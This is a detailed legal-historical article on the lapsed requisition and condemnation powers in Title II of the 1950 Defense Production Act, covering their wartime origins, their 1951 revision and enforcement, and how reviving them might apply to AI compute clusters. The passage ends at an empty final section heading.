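# Title II of the Defense Production Act: the lapsed power to requisition and condemn property, and what reviving it for AI computing would involve

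## What Title II allowed and the terms needed to follow it

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. From September 1950, Title II allowed the President to take private property, or use it temporarily, as long as the government paid the owner. At first the power covered only requisition, in which officials take property by executive order and settle the compensation afterwards. In 1951 Congress added condemnation, in which the government goes to court to acquire property, usually land and buildings. Congress let Title II lapse in June 1953 and removed its text from the Act in 2009.

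Congress passed the Act less than three months after the Korean War began. It drew on the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had given the executive branch broad control of industry during the Second World War, though much of that control had lapsed after 1945 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) divided the new powers into seven titles: priorities and allocations (I), authority to requisition (II), expansion of productive capacity and supply (III), price and wage stabilization (IV), settlement of labor disputes (V), control of consumer and real estate credit (VI) and general provisions (VII). President Truman (1951), in a *Special Message to the Congress*, grouped Titles I to III as dealing with production and Titles IV to VI as keeping the economy stable while production for war drove up prices.

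Only Titles I, III and VII of the Act remain. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Title III lets it help companies expand through loans, loan guarantees, grants and promises to buy. Title VII contains the Act's definitions, its expiration date and various other powers.

The statute gives its powers to "the President", but the President can delegate most of them, and in practice departments such as Defense and Commerce exercise them. The powers also depend on the definition of "national defense", which has broadened since Title II ended. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953) defined it as military and atomic energy programs, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling and directly related activity. The present definition, as Neenan and Nicastro describe it, also covers preparation for and recovery from natural hazards, terrorist attacks and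 other emergencies. If Congress restored Title II word for word, the title's powers would therefore reach further than they originally did, unless Congress also narrowed the definition.

### Four ways to get what the government needs

In 1951, military orders put pressure on companies that made machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that other factories use to cut metal parts. Truman told Congress that April that the government had placed more than $26 billion of military orders since the previous June and had over $58 billion still to place by the end of June 1952. Suppose that a machine-tool company in Ohio has promised its next year of output to car makers, but an aircraft-engine plant cannot start work without forty of its lathes.

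The Air Force can offer to buy, but the company can decline or quote a delivery date in 1952. The four powers below are for when an ordinary purchase does not get the government what it needs in time.

Under section 101 of Title I, the President can issue a priority order, which requires a company to accept a defense contract and perform it before its other contracts. The Ohio firm can't refuse the order for forty lathes, and it must build them before it fills the car makers' orders. But it still owns its plant, its own managers still run the shop, and the engine plant pays for the lathes as any customer would. The President can use this power only on those he finds capable of doing the work. Congress excluded employment contracts, so nobody could use a priority order to make a machinist take a job. Under the 1950 text, anyone who willfully disobeyed an order faced a fine of up to $10,000,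 a year in prison, or both.

Unlike a priority order, which applies to one contract, an allocation applies to a whole supply. The second half of section 101 lets the President direct how industry distributes or uses "materials and facilities". By April 1951, according to Truman, the government was already channeling steel, copper and aluminum to the places that needed them most. An official might fix how much steel the Ohio company can receive in a quarter, and for which products, or direct that seven of every ten lathes go to defense plants. The company keeps its property, its managers run the works within the official's limits, and its customers pay for what they buy. Section 101 contains no compensation clause, so the company gets nothing for the sales it had to forgo.

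In 1953 Congress put a condition on this power. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The President must also find that meeting defense needs in any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Because section 101 covers facilities as well as materials, an allocation can come close to a taking. An order that dictated how a factory used nearly all of its capacity would leave the owner with little control over it. The owner would still hold title, remain in possession, meet the payroll and receive the income of the business.

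The other two powers rest on eminent domain, the power of a government to take private property for public use whether or not the owner agrees. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution permits such takings but requires the government to pay "just compensation", which courts usually measure by what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. This rule spreads the cost of a public need among taxpayers instead of leaving it with the property's owner. An owner can dispute the amount or argue that no statute authorized the taking, but cannot stop an authorized taking by refusing the money.

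Suppose the Ohio company has forty finished lathes in its warehouse, crated for a car maker, and the engine plant needs them this week. A priority order for new lathes would be too slow. Under Title II the President could requisition the crated ones, after finding that the need was immediate and that every fair way of obtaining them by agreement had failed. Officials would take the lathes, and the United States would own them and decide where they went. The government would pay the company a sum set by the President. If the company thought the sum too low, it could accept part of the money and sue for more.

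The government could also requisition the use of property without taking ownership. For example, it might take over the company's main workshop for eighteen months, run it directly or through a contractor, pay the company something like rent, and then return the building.

Condemnation suits a case in which the government wants to keep the site permanently, perhaps to replace the lathe works with an engine line of its own. The government files a court case to acquire the land and buildings, and the court determines the compensation. When the case is over, the United States owns the site, runs it or hires someone to run it, and owes the company the award. A judge is therefore involved from the beginning, whereas after a requisition the government already has the property and a dissatisfied owner must sue.

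As a rule of thumb, requisition applies to goods and condemnation to land, but American statutes do not follow this strictly. A section of the atomic energy law (*42 USC 2063*, reproduced by OpenJurist) authorizes the Atomic Energy Commission to "requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" facilities that produce special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, but only to "condemn or otherwise acquire" the land under them. The DPA of 1950 mentioned only requisition, yet it included rules for returning real property, meaning land and buildings, to the original owner once the defense need had passed. So the drafters expected requisition to cover at least some real estate even before Congress added condemnation.

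When Title II lapsed, the President lost the requisition power in the DPA. As the atomic energy section shows, similar powers survived in other statutes, each limited to a particular class of property.

### Lapse, repeal and the four dates

Congress gave the DPA an end date from the start and has had to keep renewing it, at least 53 times by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A power lapses when its end date passes without a renewal, and it is repealed when Congress removes its text from the statute. Title II lapsed, and Congress repealed it 56 years later.

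| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8, 1950 | The DPA becomes law, with requisition in Title II |
| July 31, 1951 | Amendments add condemnation to Title II |
| June 30, 1953 | Title II lapses at the close of the day |
| September 30, 2009 | Congress repeals Title II |

In his signing statement, Truman said he had approved the 1951 amendments "reluctantly" and that without them the powers behind the defense program would have expired that night (Truman Library, 1951). In 1953 Congress gave the titles different end dates. Most of Titles I, III and VII would run to June 30, 1955. Titles II and VI would end on June 30, 1953, the day the new law took effect, and Titles IV and V had already ended on April 30.

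After that, Title II remained on paper but conferred no authority. The 1995 edition of the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, still has the title's heading on Justia, with the single section beneath it marked "Omitted". The 2009 edition, also on Justia, has "Repealed" in the same place. Congress made this change in the *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2009* (2009), which struck out Titles II, IV, V and VI.

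No President could have requisitioned a factory under Title II after June 1953, so the repeal changed nothing for factory owners. It did change how Congress could revive the power. While the old text remained, Congress could have given it a new end date. Now Congress would have to enact a new requisition power and choose the wording again.

A lapse can be short, and Congress can undo it retroactively. The whole DPA expired on October 20, 1990, and Congress renewed it on August 17, 1991. Neenan and Nicastro note that the renewal took effect as of the expiration date. Most of the Act lapsed again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, 2026. On October 8, 2026, the Department of Energy announced plans to provide up to $150 million of Title III money to refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart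 American Refinery*, 2026), so the administration evidently still regarded Title III as usable a week after the extension's end date.

Congress headed Title II "Authority to requisition" in 1950. It added "and condemn" in the Act of July 31, 1951, according to a note to the US Code that the legal website ChanRobles reproduces under *Authority to Requisition and Condemn*. A note in the 2012 edition of the Code, on Justia, cites a different section of the 1951 Act for the change but gives the same date and wording. Writers often date the longer heading to 1950, which is an easy mistake to make because the Code printed that heading for decades.

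The name "Title II" may soon cause a second confusion. A bill before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would close the gaps in the DPA's numbering by renaming the present Title III "Title II". The new Title II would cover loans, purchases and other financial help for industry, not requisition. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), reports that the House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

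### Why a law about equipment bears on AI

A compute cluster is a large group of AI chips, usually in a data center, connected by fast networks so that they run as one machine. Companies use clusters to train AI models and to run them for customers. Like machine tools in 1951, clusters are expensive and slow to build, and much work depends on them. A government that suddenly needed one for defense might not have time to build its own.

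The 1950 version of Title II covered equipment, supplies and component parts, and the materials and facilities needed to make, service or operate them. Much of a cluster fits that description on its face. The chips, cables and cooling machinery are equipment, and the data center that houses them is a facility on a piece of land. Each of the four powers could roughly apply to a cluster. A priority order might put a defense agency's computing job ahead of those of paying customers, and an allocation might reserve a share of the cluster's capacity for such jobs. Through requisition, the government could take the chips, or run the whole cluster for some months while the company still owned it. Condemnation would give it the building and the land. The DPA now authorizes only priority orders and allocations, and it is debatable how well even those fit computing.

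The comparison with the lathe factory is weaker for what runs on the machines. Forty crated lathes are useful to any factory with electricity and trained machinists. A cluster needs specialized software and engineers who know that particular system, and the most valuable thing on it may be a trained model, which is data and can be copied. The 1950 list of property does not mention software or data.

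## 1940 to 1950: the wartime requisition laws and the 1950 text

Congress took much of the 1950 property list, and most of the accompanying procedure, from a 1941 law, which had followed a narrower one.

The narrower Act dates from October 10, 1940, before the United States entered the war. According to the notes in the United States Code's *Requisition of Military Equipment, Materials and Supplies* (2014), it let the President requisition certain military and naval materials whose export the law had prohibited or curtailed, and it provided for compensation. Suppose a Connecticut firm had built aircraft engines for a foreign air force and the government then banned their export. If the US Army wanted the engines, the government could take them even if the owner would not sell. Five days after the Act became law, an executive order set out how officials were to administer it.

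A year later, *To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property* (1941) dropped the link to exports. From October 16, 1941, the President could requisition military or naval equipment, supplies and munitions, their component parts, and the machinery, tools or materials needed to make, service or operate them. The House passed the bill by 241 to 136 on August 5, four months before Pearl Harbor, according to the online vote database Voteview (*77th Congress > House > Vote 60*). Perhaps to reassure doubters, Congress specified that the Act did not let officials requisition or register guns that people lawfully kept for protection or sport, or impair the right to bear arms. It also exempted machinery in actual use at an operating factory or business that could not run without it.

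After several extensions, both Acts expired on June 30, 1946. It is hard to establish how often officials used them. The 1941 Act required the President to report to Congress on its operation at least every six months, and any count of takings would be in those reports. The notes in the United States Code give no figures. Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history of the DPA for the US Army War College, attributes much of the wartime mobilization to the War Production Board, which set priorities and allocated scarce materials under the Second War Powers Act. Its account of those years doesn't mention the two requisition laws. The omission would make sense if officials treated requisition as a last resort, but the survey is short, so this is weak evidence of how often they used it.

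### How the power came back

When North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, both Acts had been out of force for four years. On July 19, President Truman sent Congress a message about the war, which the Truman Library (1950) reproduces. He said he would ask for about $10 billion more for defense and warned that the extra orders would worsen existing shortages. Steel mills, for example, had been running at full capacity before the war began and still could not meet demand.

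Truman therefore asked for laws to set priorities, allocate materials, limit their nonessential use and prevent hoarding, and for power to requisition supplies and materials, "particularly excessive and unnecessary inventories". A manufacturer that expects copper to run short has reason to stockpile it, and its purchases make the shortage worse. Section 102 of the new Act prohibited people from accumulating designated scarce materials beyond their reasonable needs, or for resale above the market price. Requisition would let the government take materials that had already been stockpiled and use them.

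The bill moved quickly. Hearings began on July 24, and both banking committees had finished theirs by July 27. The House worked on H.R. 9176, which became the DPA, and the Senate committee worked on a companion bill, S. 3936.

The loudest argument that summer was over price and wage controls, which Truman had not requested but some members of Congress wanted in the bill. In identical letters to the two committee chairmen on August 1, Truman (1950) wrote that he would accept more authority than he had requested if Congress met certain conditions, but otherwise wanted the bill passed without it. In an August 18 letter, also held by the Truman Library (1950), he complained that senators had flooded the bill with amendments to its price and wage provisions, and that other pending amendments would weaken its "production features", a phrase that could have referred to requisition, priorities or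 loans to industry.

The House had already passed H.R. 9176 on August 10, by 383 votes to 12 according to Voteview's *81st Congress > House > Vote 227*. That single vote covered a whole mobilization program and came seven weeks into a war, while the 1941 vote was on a requisition bill alone, so comparing the two does not show that opposition to requisition had disappeared. Both houses approved the final text on September 1, as Bell relates, and Truman signed it a week later.

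The law Truman signed gave him a wider power than he had requested. His message had mentioned supplies and materials, but section 201 also covered facilities. That addition may have come from the administration's own draft or from Congress. The most likely places to find an explanation are the committee reports on the two bills, *House Report 2759* (1950) and Senate Report 2250, which includes separate views from some senators.

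### Section 201, step by step

Title II was a single section, about a page long. It began by listing the property the President could take, from equipment and supplies to the materials and facilities needed to produce or run them. A truck would count as equipment, for example, and the plant that built it as a facility.

Elsewhere in the Act, Congress defined "materials" to include raw materials, products, components and "technical information, and processes", so the power was not limited to physical objects. An engineering drawing or a method of hardening steel could count as a material, which is the closest the 1950 text comes to software. Congress defined "facilities" only by excluding farms, places of worship and private homes. A farmer's land therefore could not be requisitioned as a facility, but a tractor on it would still count as equipment.

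The President had to make three findings before taking any property. The forty crated lathes in the Ohio warehouse, which the company had promised to a car maker, show how each would work.

The President had to find that the use of the property was needed for the national defense. In 1950 "national defense" meant the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense, together with military aid to allies. An aircraft-engine plant working for the Air Force would easily meet this test.

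The need also had to be "immediate and impending", with no time to wait and no other source of supply. If a dealer in Cleveland had forty similar lathes for sale, the President could not properly take the ones in the warehouse. The President also could not properly take them in March for an engine line opening the following winter if the Ohio company could build new ones by then.

Finally, officials had to have exhausted every other means of getting the use of the property on fair and reasonable terms. This seems to require at least a serious offer to buy or rent, which the owner either refused or answered with an unreasonable price. The section did not list the other means, so an owner could argue that officials should have tried a priority order first, since one would also have produced lathes at an ordinary price.

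The President, or an official acting for the President, made these findings without going to court or holding a hearing. Congress exempted the whole DPA from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Any order under the DPA had to come with a statement that officials had consulted industry, or that special circumstances had made this impracticable, but the order remained valid even if the statement was inaccurate.

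Section 201 let owners contest the price but provided no way to contest the findings. An owner who believed the government had never made a fair offer would presumably have had to bring a separate suit, arguing that the President had exceeded his authority under the statute.

After requisitioning property, the President had to promptly determine the just compensation owed under the Fifth Amendment. He had to value the property as of the time of the requisition, so the owner got nothing extra if, for example, lathe prices doubled over the following year.

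Suppose the President sets the award for the lathes at $1 million and the company thinks they are worth $1.3 million. The company can accept the $1 million and give up any further claim. If it refuses, the government must promptly pay it 75 percent of the award, or $750,000, and the company can sue for more. It has three years from the date of the award to sue, either in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States, or in any federal district court. District courts could ordinarily hear such claims only up to $10,000, but Congress lifted that limit for requisitions.

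If the court agrees that the lathes were worth $1.3 million, the government owes the company another $550,000. If the court decides on $900,000, the company gets another $150,000 and ends up with less than it was first offered. If the court decides on $700,000, the company has already received too much, and section 201 had no provision for recovering the excess.

Congress provided no separate funding for Title II. For Title III, it allowed agencies to borrow up to $600 million from the Treasury and authorized up to $1.4 billion in appropriations. Compensation for requisitioned property had to come from general appropriations for the Act, so an administration would have needed to secure funds before taking anything expensive.

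The rest of the section covered property the government no longer needed, and it gave the former owner of a building stronger rights than it gave the former owner of a machine.

Once the President decided that the defense program no longer needed a piece of real property, the government had to return it to the original owner, if the owner wanted it and paid its fair value. If they disagreed about that value, three appraisers settled it. The President chose one, the owner chose another, and those two chose the third. The government and the owner split the cost of the appraisal.

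The President could dispose of personal property, meaning movable goods such as machines, on any terms that seemed appropriate. The former owner was to get a chance to buy it back, but only "to the extent feasible and practicable", and the President determined its fair value without appraisers.

The law guarded against cheap sales to somebody else. Suppose one of the lathes is now worth $18,000, and officials are about to sell it privately to a dealer for $12,000. They should offer it to the Ohio company at the highest price anyone else would pay, which is the dealer's $12,000. They could instead hold a public auction and give the company reasonable notice, and the company would then have to bid like everyone else.

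Officials didn't have to make any such offer for an item worth less than $1,000, or for fungibles, goods whose units are interchangeable, such as steel bars of one grade or barrels of fuel oil. The former owner of fungible goods had no particular reason to want the same units back.

### What Congress changed from the 1941 Act

The three findings repeat those of the 1941 Act almost word for word, but most of the other terms differ. The table compares the two laws as Congress first enacted them.

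| Term | 1941 Act | Section 201 in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | During the emergency declared in May 1941, to June 30, 1943 at the latest | To June 30, 1952; no declared emergency necessary |
| Equipment and supplies | Military or naval | Any |
| Means of making or running them | Machinery, tools, materials | Materials, facilities |
| What the government takes | The property | The property or its use |
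| Machinery in use at a running business | Exempt if necessary to the business | No exemption |
| Personal firearms | Exempt | No exemption |
| Measure of payment | Fair market value | Just compensation under the Fifth Amendment |
| Payment if the owner refuses the award | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Time limit for suing | None in the Act | Three years |
| Disputes over the price of returned property | Courts decide | Appraisers decide for real property, the President for personal property |
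| Last date for returning property | December 31, 1943 | None |

According to the United States Code, Congress amended the main section of the 1941 Act four times between 1942 and 1945, so some of these changes may date from the war years rather than from 1950.

Adding "facilities" extended the power to land and buildings. The 1941 Act let officials take idle machines from a foundry but not the foundry itself, whereas section 201 let them take the whole property, including the furnaces and yard. Summaries of the DPA sometimes omit this change, as Bell does in describing Title II as a power over equipment and supplies.

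The words "or the use thereof" allowed the government to take property temporarily. In 1941, Congress authorized only the taking of the property itself, so if the Navy needed a crane for six months, the government would have had to buy it at full value and sell it back afterwards. From 1950 it could pay for six months' use instead, and the owner kept any rise in the crane's value. Temporary use was cheaper for the Treasury and less drastic for the owner, so it was probably a more realistic choice for something as large as a factory. But the President could find compensation hard to calculate, because section 201 required a valuation as of the time of the taking, when nobody might know how long the occupation would last.

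The third big change was the removal of the exemption for machinery in use. In 1941, the government could requisition a crated or idle lathe, but not one that a business was using and needed to operate. The exemption protected existing production, since taking one necessary machine can stop a whole line. Without it, the President could decide that an engine plant's work mattered more than a car maker's and take machines the car maker was using.

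These three changes depended on one another. A working factory consists largely of machinery in use, so if the old exemption had stayed, the new power over facilities would have covered little more than closed plants. With the exemption gone, the government could take over an operating business, run it temporarily and return it. It could not take the workforce, because Section 201 covered property and did not require workers to stay.

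Congress also removed the word "military". The 1941 Act had covered "military or naval equipment", a phrase that would not normally describe civilian equipment such as a delivery truck. Under the 1950 text, the President could take any equipment that the defense program needed.

The larger advance payment helped owners. Under the 1941 Act, the Ohio company would have received only $500,000 if it refused its $1 million award, with the rest delayed until a court decided the case. A company with wages to pay and new machines to buy might well have accepted a low offer instead of waiting. With $750,000, it could better afford to sue. The government took on slightly more risk, because it would now overpay whenever a court valued the property at less than three-quarters of the award, rather than less than half.

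Replacing "fair market value" with the constitutional standard probably made little difference to ordinary goods such as lathes, which have a market price, because courts usually treat market value as just compensation. It may have mattered more for the new kinds of taking, such as eighteen months' possession of a specialized factory, which might have no market price.

Section 201 gave owners weaker rights to recover their property than the 1941 Act had. The 1941 Act set a deadline of the end of 1943, by which an owner who paid fair value could recover any property the government still held, even if the government still needed it. Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 1946. Section 201 set no deadline, so the government could keep a building for as long as the President judged that the defense program needed it. As worded, Title II would not have obliged the government to return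 anything even when the title ended.

The President no longer had to report to Congress every six months on requisitions. Instead, Congress set up a Joint Committee on Defense Production, with five members from each house, to study all the programs under the Act and report from time to time. Congress also kept the right to end any section early by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that does not need the President's signature.

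As first enacted, Title II was to expire on June 30, 1952, but after June 30, 1951 the President could use it only as far as necessary to help carry out defense contracts the government had already signed. These terms, which gave the President full use of Title II for less than ten months, stood until Congress amended the Act in July 1951.

### How the government could enforce a requisition

Congress put a criminal penalty for disobeying priority orders and allocations in Title I but no equivalent in Title II. If the Ohio company had locked its warehouse and refused to hand over the lathes, its managers would not have committed an offense under section 201.

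The government's main remedy was section 706, in Title VII, which let the President ask a court to order anyone who was violating the Act, or was about to, to stop or to comply. If the President showed a violation, the court had to grant an order of this kind. The government did not have to post a bond, the security that courts often require in case an injunction turns out to be wrong. Anyone who disobeyed the order risked punishment for contempt of court.

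The request for an injunction had to concern a violation of a "provision of this Act", but section 201 only authorized the President to act and did not require owners to do anything. An owner could have opposed the injunction by arguing that keeping the warehouse locked violated no provision.

The government had a reasonable answer. Section 704 let the President issue any orders necessary to carry out the Act, and another part of section 706 gave district courts jurisdiction over violations of those orders. Officials would have been wise to order the company in writing to deliver the lathes by a certain day, and to sue if it disobeyed. They might also have argued that the United States already owned the lathes and was entitled to possession like any other owner.

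The DPA made it a crime for a company to hide its inventory from the government, but not to refuse to give that inventory up. To find stockpiles to requisition, officials could use Section 705 to demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. They first had to define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already had adequate data. Anyone who willfully refused to comply faced a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both.

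The car maker that had ordered the forty lathes might want to sue the Ohio company for breach of contract for not delivering them. Section 707 barred any claim for damages that resulted from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later held the order invalid. The Ohio company could therefore hand over the lathes without first determining whether the President's findings were sound.

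Under section 706, the end of a title also did not defeat suits over rights that had arisen before then, including suits not yet filed. If officials requisitioned a machine in the last week of Title II, its owner could still refuse the award, collect 75 percent of it and go to court for the rest.

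## 1951 to 1953: condemnation is added and the powers are used

Congress rewrote Title II on July 31, 1951, less than eleven months after Truman signed it. Section 102 of the amending act revised section 201 and the heading, according to the note on ChanRobles. The government could still requisition equipment and supplies, but it could no longer requisition most real estate and had to buy it or condemn it in court instead.

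### How Congress divided the two powers

The requisition procedure stayed in subsection (a), with the same three findings, 75 percent payment to owners who refused the award, and three years to sue. Congress added a sentence at the end of the subsection barring the President from acquiring real property under it, except for "equipment and facilities, and buildings and other structures, to be demolished" and used as scrap or secondhand materials.

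The exception is ambiguous. If "to be demolished" applies to everything before it, officials could requisition a fixed plant only to tear it down, for instance to recover the steel from an abandoned rolling mill. If it applies only to buildings and other structures, officials could still requisition a working factory as a "facility". A government lawyer could have supported the second reading by pointing out that subsection (a) still listed facilities among the things the President could take.

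The narrower reading seems better. The comma before "to be demolished" suggests that the phrase covers the whole list, and Congress put "real property, including facilities" under condemnation in the new subsection (b). That subsection's protections would have meant little if officials could avoid them by requisitioning a factory instead of condemning it. Under this reading, "facilities" in subsection (a) would still have covered plant that is not real estate, such as a floating power station.

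Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown*, the 1952 case over Truman's seizure of the steel mills, gives this reading a little support. Jackson named two ways Congress let the government obtain a plant for its own needs. It could seize a plant that had failed to fill a compulsory government order, or it could condemn one, even if only for temporary use. He did not list requisition, but he was summarizing several statutes in a few lines and did not discuss the wording of this one.

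On the narrower reading, officials in the spring of 1951 could have requisitioned the Ohio company's main workshop for eighteen months, but from August they would have needed a court case to take it. The forty crated lathes in the warehouse were movable goods, so the amendment did not protect them from requisition.

Subsection (b) let the President acquire real property by purchase, donation or condemnation whenever he deemed it "necessary in the interest of national defense". He did not have to find that the need was immediate or that no other source of supply existed, so on paper he could justify taking a factory more easily than taking a lathe. The factory's owner was instead protected by court procedure, because a judge controlled when the government could take possession and how much it paid.

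The government could condemn full ownership, temporary use or any "other interest" in the property, which would include a lease or a pipeline right of way. It could also take personal property located on the site or used with it. If it condemned the lathe works, it could take the machines on the shop floor and perhaps the company's delivery trucks without making the three findings for them, but it could not use subsection (b) to take the trucks alone.

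Before filing a case, officials had to try to acquire the property by negotiation. They could skip this step if the President judged that negotiating would cause a delay contrary to the interest of national defense, for example because nobody was sure who owned the land or because it had too many owners. This duty was lighter than the one for requisition, which required officials to exhaust every other means first.

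### When the government got possession and when the owner got paid

Congress let the government bring condemnation cases in any court with jurisdiction over them, usually the federal district court where the land lay. The proceedings followed the general federal condemnation law of 1888 or any other applicable federal statute.

If the government filed only a condemnation petition, the owner could keep possession until final judgment, which might be years away. To take possession sooner, the government had to use the Declaration of Taking Act, which the U.S. Congress (1931) had passed to speed up the construction of public buildings and works outside the District of Columbia.

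Under that Act, the official with authority to acquire the land signs a declaration that the United States is taking it. The declaration identifies the land, includes a plan of it, and states the legal authority for the taking, the public use, the interest taken and the government's estimate of just compensation. The government files the declaration with its petition or at any time before judgment, and deposits the estimated sum with the court. Once it has done both, the United States owns the land or whatever lesser interest the declaration specifies. The former owner is then entitled to compensation, which the court determines later in the same case.

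Suppose that in March 1952 the government wants the Ohio company's whole site for an aircraft-engine line. It offers $4 million and the company refuses. The government then files a petition and a declaration of taking in the district court and deposits $4 million. The site becomes federal property that day, and the judge can then order the company to leave.

The company can ask for its money at once. Unless somebody disputes who owned the site, the 1951 amendment requires the court to promptly pay out at least 75 percent of the deposit, which here means at least $3 million. The 1931 Act allows the court to release the whole deposit.

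In March 1954 the court decides that the site was worth $5 million. The company receives the $1 million still in the deposit and another $1 million from the government. The government also owes 6 percent annual interest on the $1 million it had not deposited, or $120,000 over two years. The company earns no interest on the $4 million deposit, even on the part that stayed with the court. Owners therefore lost interest on money they had to leave there, and the 75 percent rule reduced that loss.

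If the court had valued the site at $3.5 million instead, the company would have received another $500,000, and the remaining $500,000 of the deposit would have gone back to the government. Early payment was "without prejudice to any party", so taking the money did not weaken the company's claim.

Condemnation left an owner better placed than requisition did. The owner of a condemned factory was already in court, so had no deadline for suing. The court also held the full estimated compensation, whereas an owner of requisitioned goods who refused the award had to win a judgment to get the last quarter of it.

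To take possession early, the government needed the whole estimated sum in cash on the day it filed. It also could no longer back out cheaply. If the court had valued the site at $8 million, the government would have owed that amount for a factory it already owned. In return, the government got a judge's order for possession. Title II provided no equally direct way to make an owner hand over requisitioned goods.

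The 1931 Act covered land, easements and rights of way, and the first page of the rules on declarations does not mention machines. Because section 201 let the government condemn machines together with a site, a court would probably have allowed one declaration to cover both. But an owner could have objected to losing movable equipment before the final judgment.

Congress also removed a delay caused by an older statute, which required the Attorney General to approve the government's title to land. Under section 201, officials could occupy and build on the property before receiving that approval.

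### The wartime model

Most of the language of subsection (b) came from the Second War Powers Act. Title II of that Act (U.S. Congress, 1942) let the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and other bodies the President authorized, condemn real property for "military, naval, or other war purposes". It covered nearly the same property as the 1951 subsection, including the temporary use of a site and the personal property on it.

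The main difference was in the rules for taking possession. In 1942 the government could take possession as soon as it filed its petition, "notwithstanding any other law", without depositing any money. The Ohio company could have lost its workshop the day the government went to court, and the section guaranteed it no money until the case was over. Officials could instead use a declaration of taking, but they did not need one to take possession.

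| Term | Second War Powers Act, Title II (1942) | Section 201(b) (1951) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Military, naval or other war purposes | National defense |
| Who could start a case | Secretaries of War and the Navy, and others the President authorized | The President, who could delegate |
| Negotiation first | Not required | Required, unless the delay would harm defense |
| Possession before judgment | From the filing of the petition | Only after a declaration of taking and a deposit |
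| Money before judgment | No guarantee | At least 75 percent of the deposit, on request, unless title was in dispute |
| When the need ended | Sale, lease or other disposal | Original owner could buy the property back at fair value |
| Last day of the power | December 28, 1945 | June 30, 1953 |

Congress gave owners much more protection in 1951 than it had in 1942. The war was smaller this time, and Congress may have concluded that if the government had time to prepare a declaration of taking, it also had time to find the money.

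The amendment also broadened the right to buy property back. The 1950 rule for personal property covered goods "requisitioned" under the title. The amended rule covered personal property "acquired" under it, which included machines the government had condemned or bought along with a factory. The rule for land already referred to property "acquired," so after the amendment an owner who had voluntarily sold a site under subsection (b) could also buy it back at fair value once the defense program no longer needed it.

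Two features of the 1950 requisition power also come from the Second War Powers Act of 1942. In Title VI of that Act, passed in the first months of the war against Germany and Japan, Congress removed the 1941 law's exemption for machinery in use and replaced its market-value test with the Fifth Amendment standard. The DPA kept both changes, so Congress did not have to decide afresh during the Korean War that the government should be able to take machinery in use.

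### Why requisition was not enough

The 1950 text already contained rules for returning "real property acquired under this title", so it is not obvious why Congress had to add a power to acquire real property a year later.

The President could requisition facilities, but not land in general. A foundry would count as a facility, but an empty field next to it or a farm in the path of a new runway would not. The rules for returning real property would have applied to the foundry, but they did not give the President any way to acquire the field.

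The negotiation clause of 1951 suggests another reason, since it provided for land whose owner was in doubt and for sites with many owners. Requisition suited neither because it ended with an award to "the person entitled to receive" it. A factory site might have a mortgage lender, a tenant and heirs disputing a will. A court could bring them all into one condemnation case, transfer clear ownership to the United States and divide the money afterwards.

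Requisition was also badly suited to building new plants. To take a site for a smelter that would open in 1953, the President would have had to find in 1951 that the need was "immediate and impending" and could not wait. Subsection (b) required only that he consider the site necessary.

The government had no general wartime condemnation power to fall back on. Congress had added one in 1942 to a 1917 law on condemning land for military purposes, but it could not be used after December 28, 1945, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2004). The cut-off did not apply to the rest of the 1917 law, so the Army may still have been able to condemn land for a base. A civilian agency that wanted a site for an aluminum plant would have had a harder time finding authority.

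These explanations are based on the wording of the statutes. The committee reports on the 1951 bill would be better evidence of what members of Congress intended, especially whether they moved factories from requisition to condemnation to protect owners or just to tidy up the procedure.

### Who held the power

Truman started delegating the Act's powers on September 9, 1950, the day after he signed it. *Executive Order 10161* (Truman Library) divided the priority and allocation powers by commodity. For example, the Secretary of the Interior got petroleum, gas, solid fuels and electric power, and the Secretary of Agriculture got food.

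Part II of the same order gave the power to requisition property to officials including the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of the Interior and a commissioner of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railroads and trucking. If Truman divided this power as he divided the power over priorities, the Secretary of the Interior would have decided whether to take a stock of fuel oil, and the commissioner whether to take trucks or freight cars.

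These officials had the power from the second day of the Act, but Truman was in no hurry to intervene in industry. According to Bell, he began with agencies for prices and wages and left mobilization to a weak planning board. After China entered the war in late November, Truman created the Office of Defense Mobilization to direct the whole effort and put Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, in charge. Nineteen agencies came under Wilson's direction.

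One of them was the Defense Production Administration, which has the same initials as the Act. Truman's January 1951 order, *Establishing the Defense Production Administration* (Truman Library), set up the agency and transferred to its Administrator the requisition powers that Commerce, Interior and the commissioner had held. The Administrator needed Senate confirmation and worked under Wilson's direction and control.

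The same order gave the Administrator those officials' powers over priorities and allocations. It also gave him their functions under section 708, which allowed companies to make voluntary defense agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. This arrangement probably made requisition less likely, because the Administrator had to exhaust other means first and already controlled most of them. An official who held only the requisition power might have looked for occasions to use it.

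Truman issued both orders before Congress added the condemnation power in July. The January order transferred requisition functions that he had already delegated, so it probably did not cover condemnation. The Administrator would have needed a further delegation, or a broad reading of the existing one, before asking for a factory site to be condemned.

A delegation also left open practical matters such as what a requisition notice had to contain, who would value the goods and how an owner could apply for payment. Section 704 of the Act let the President make rules on all of these. Any general regulations on requisition would have appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and orders.

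### What is known about actual takings

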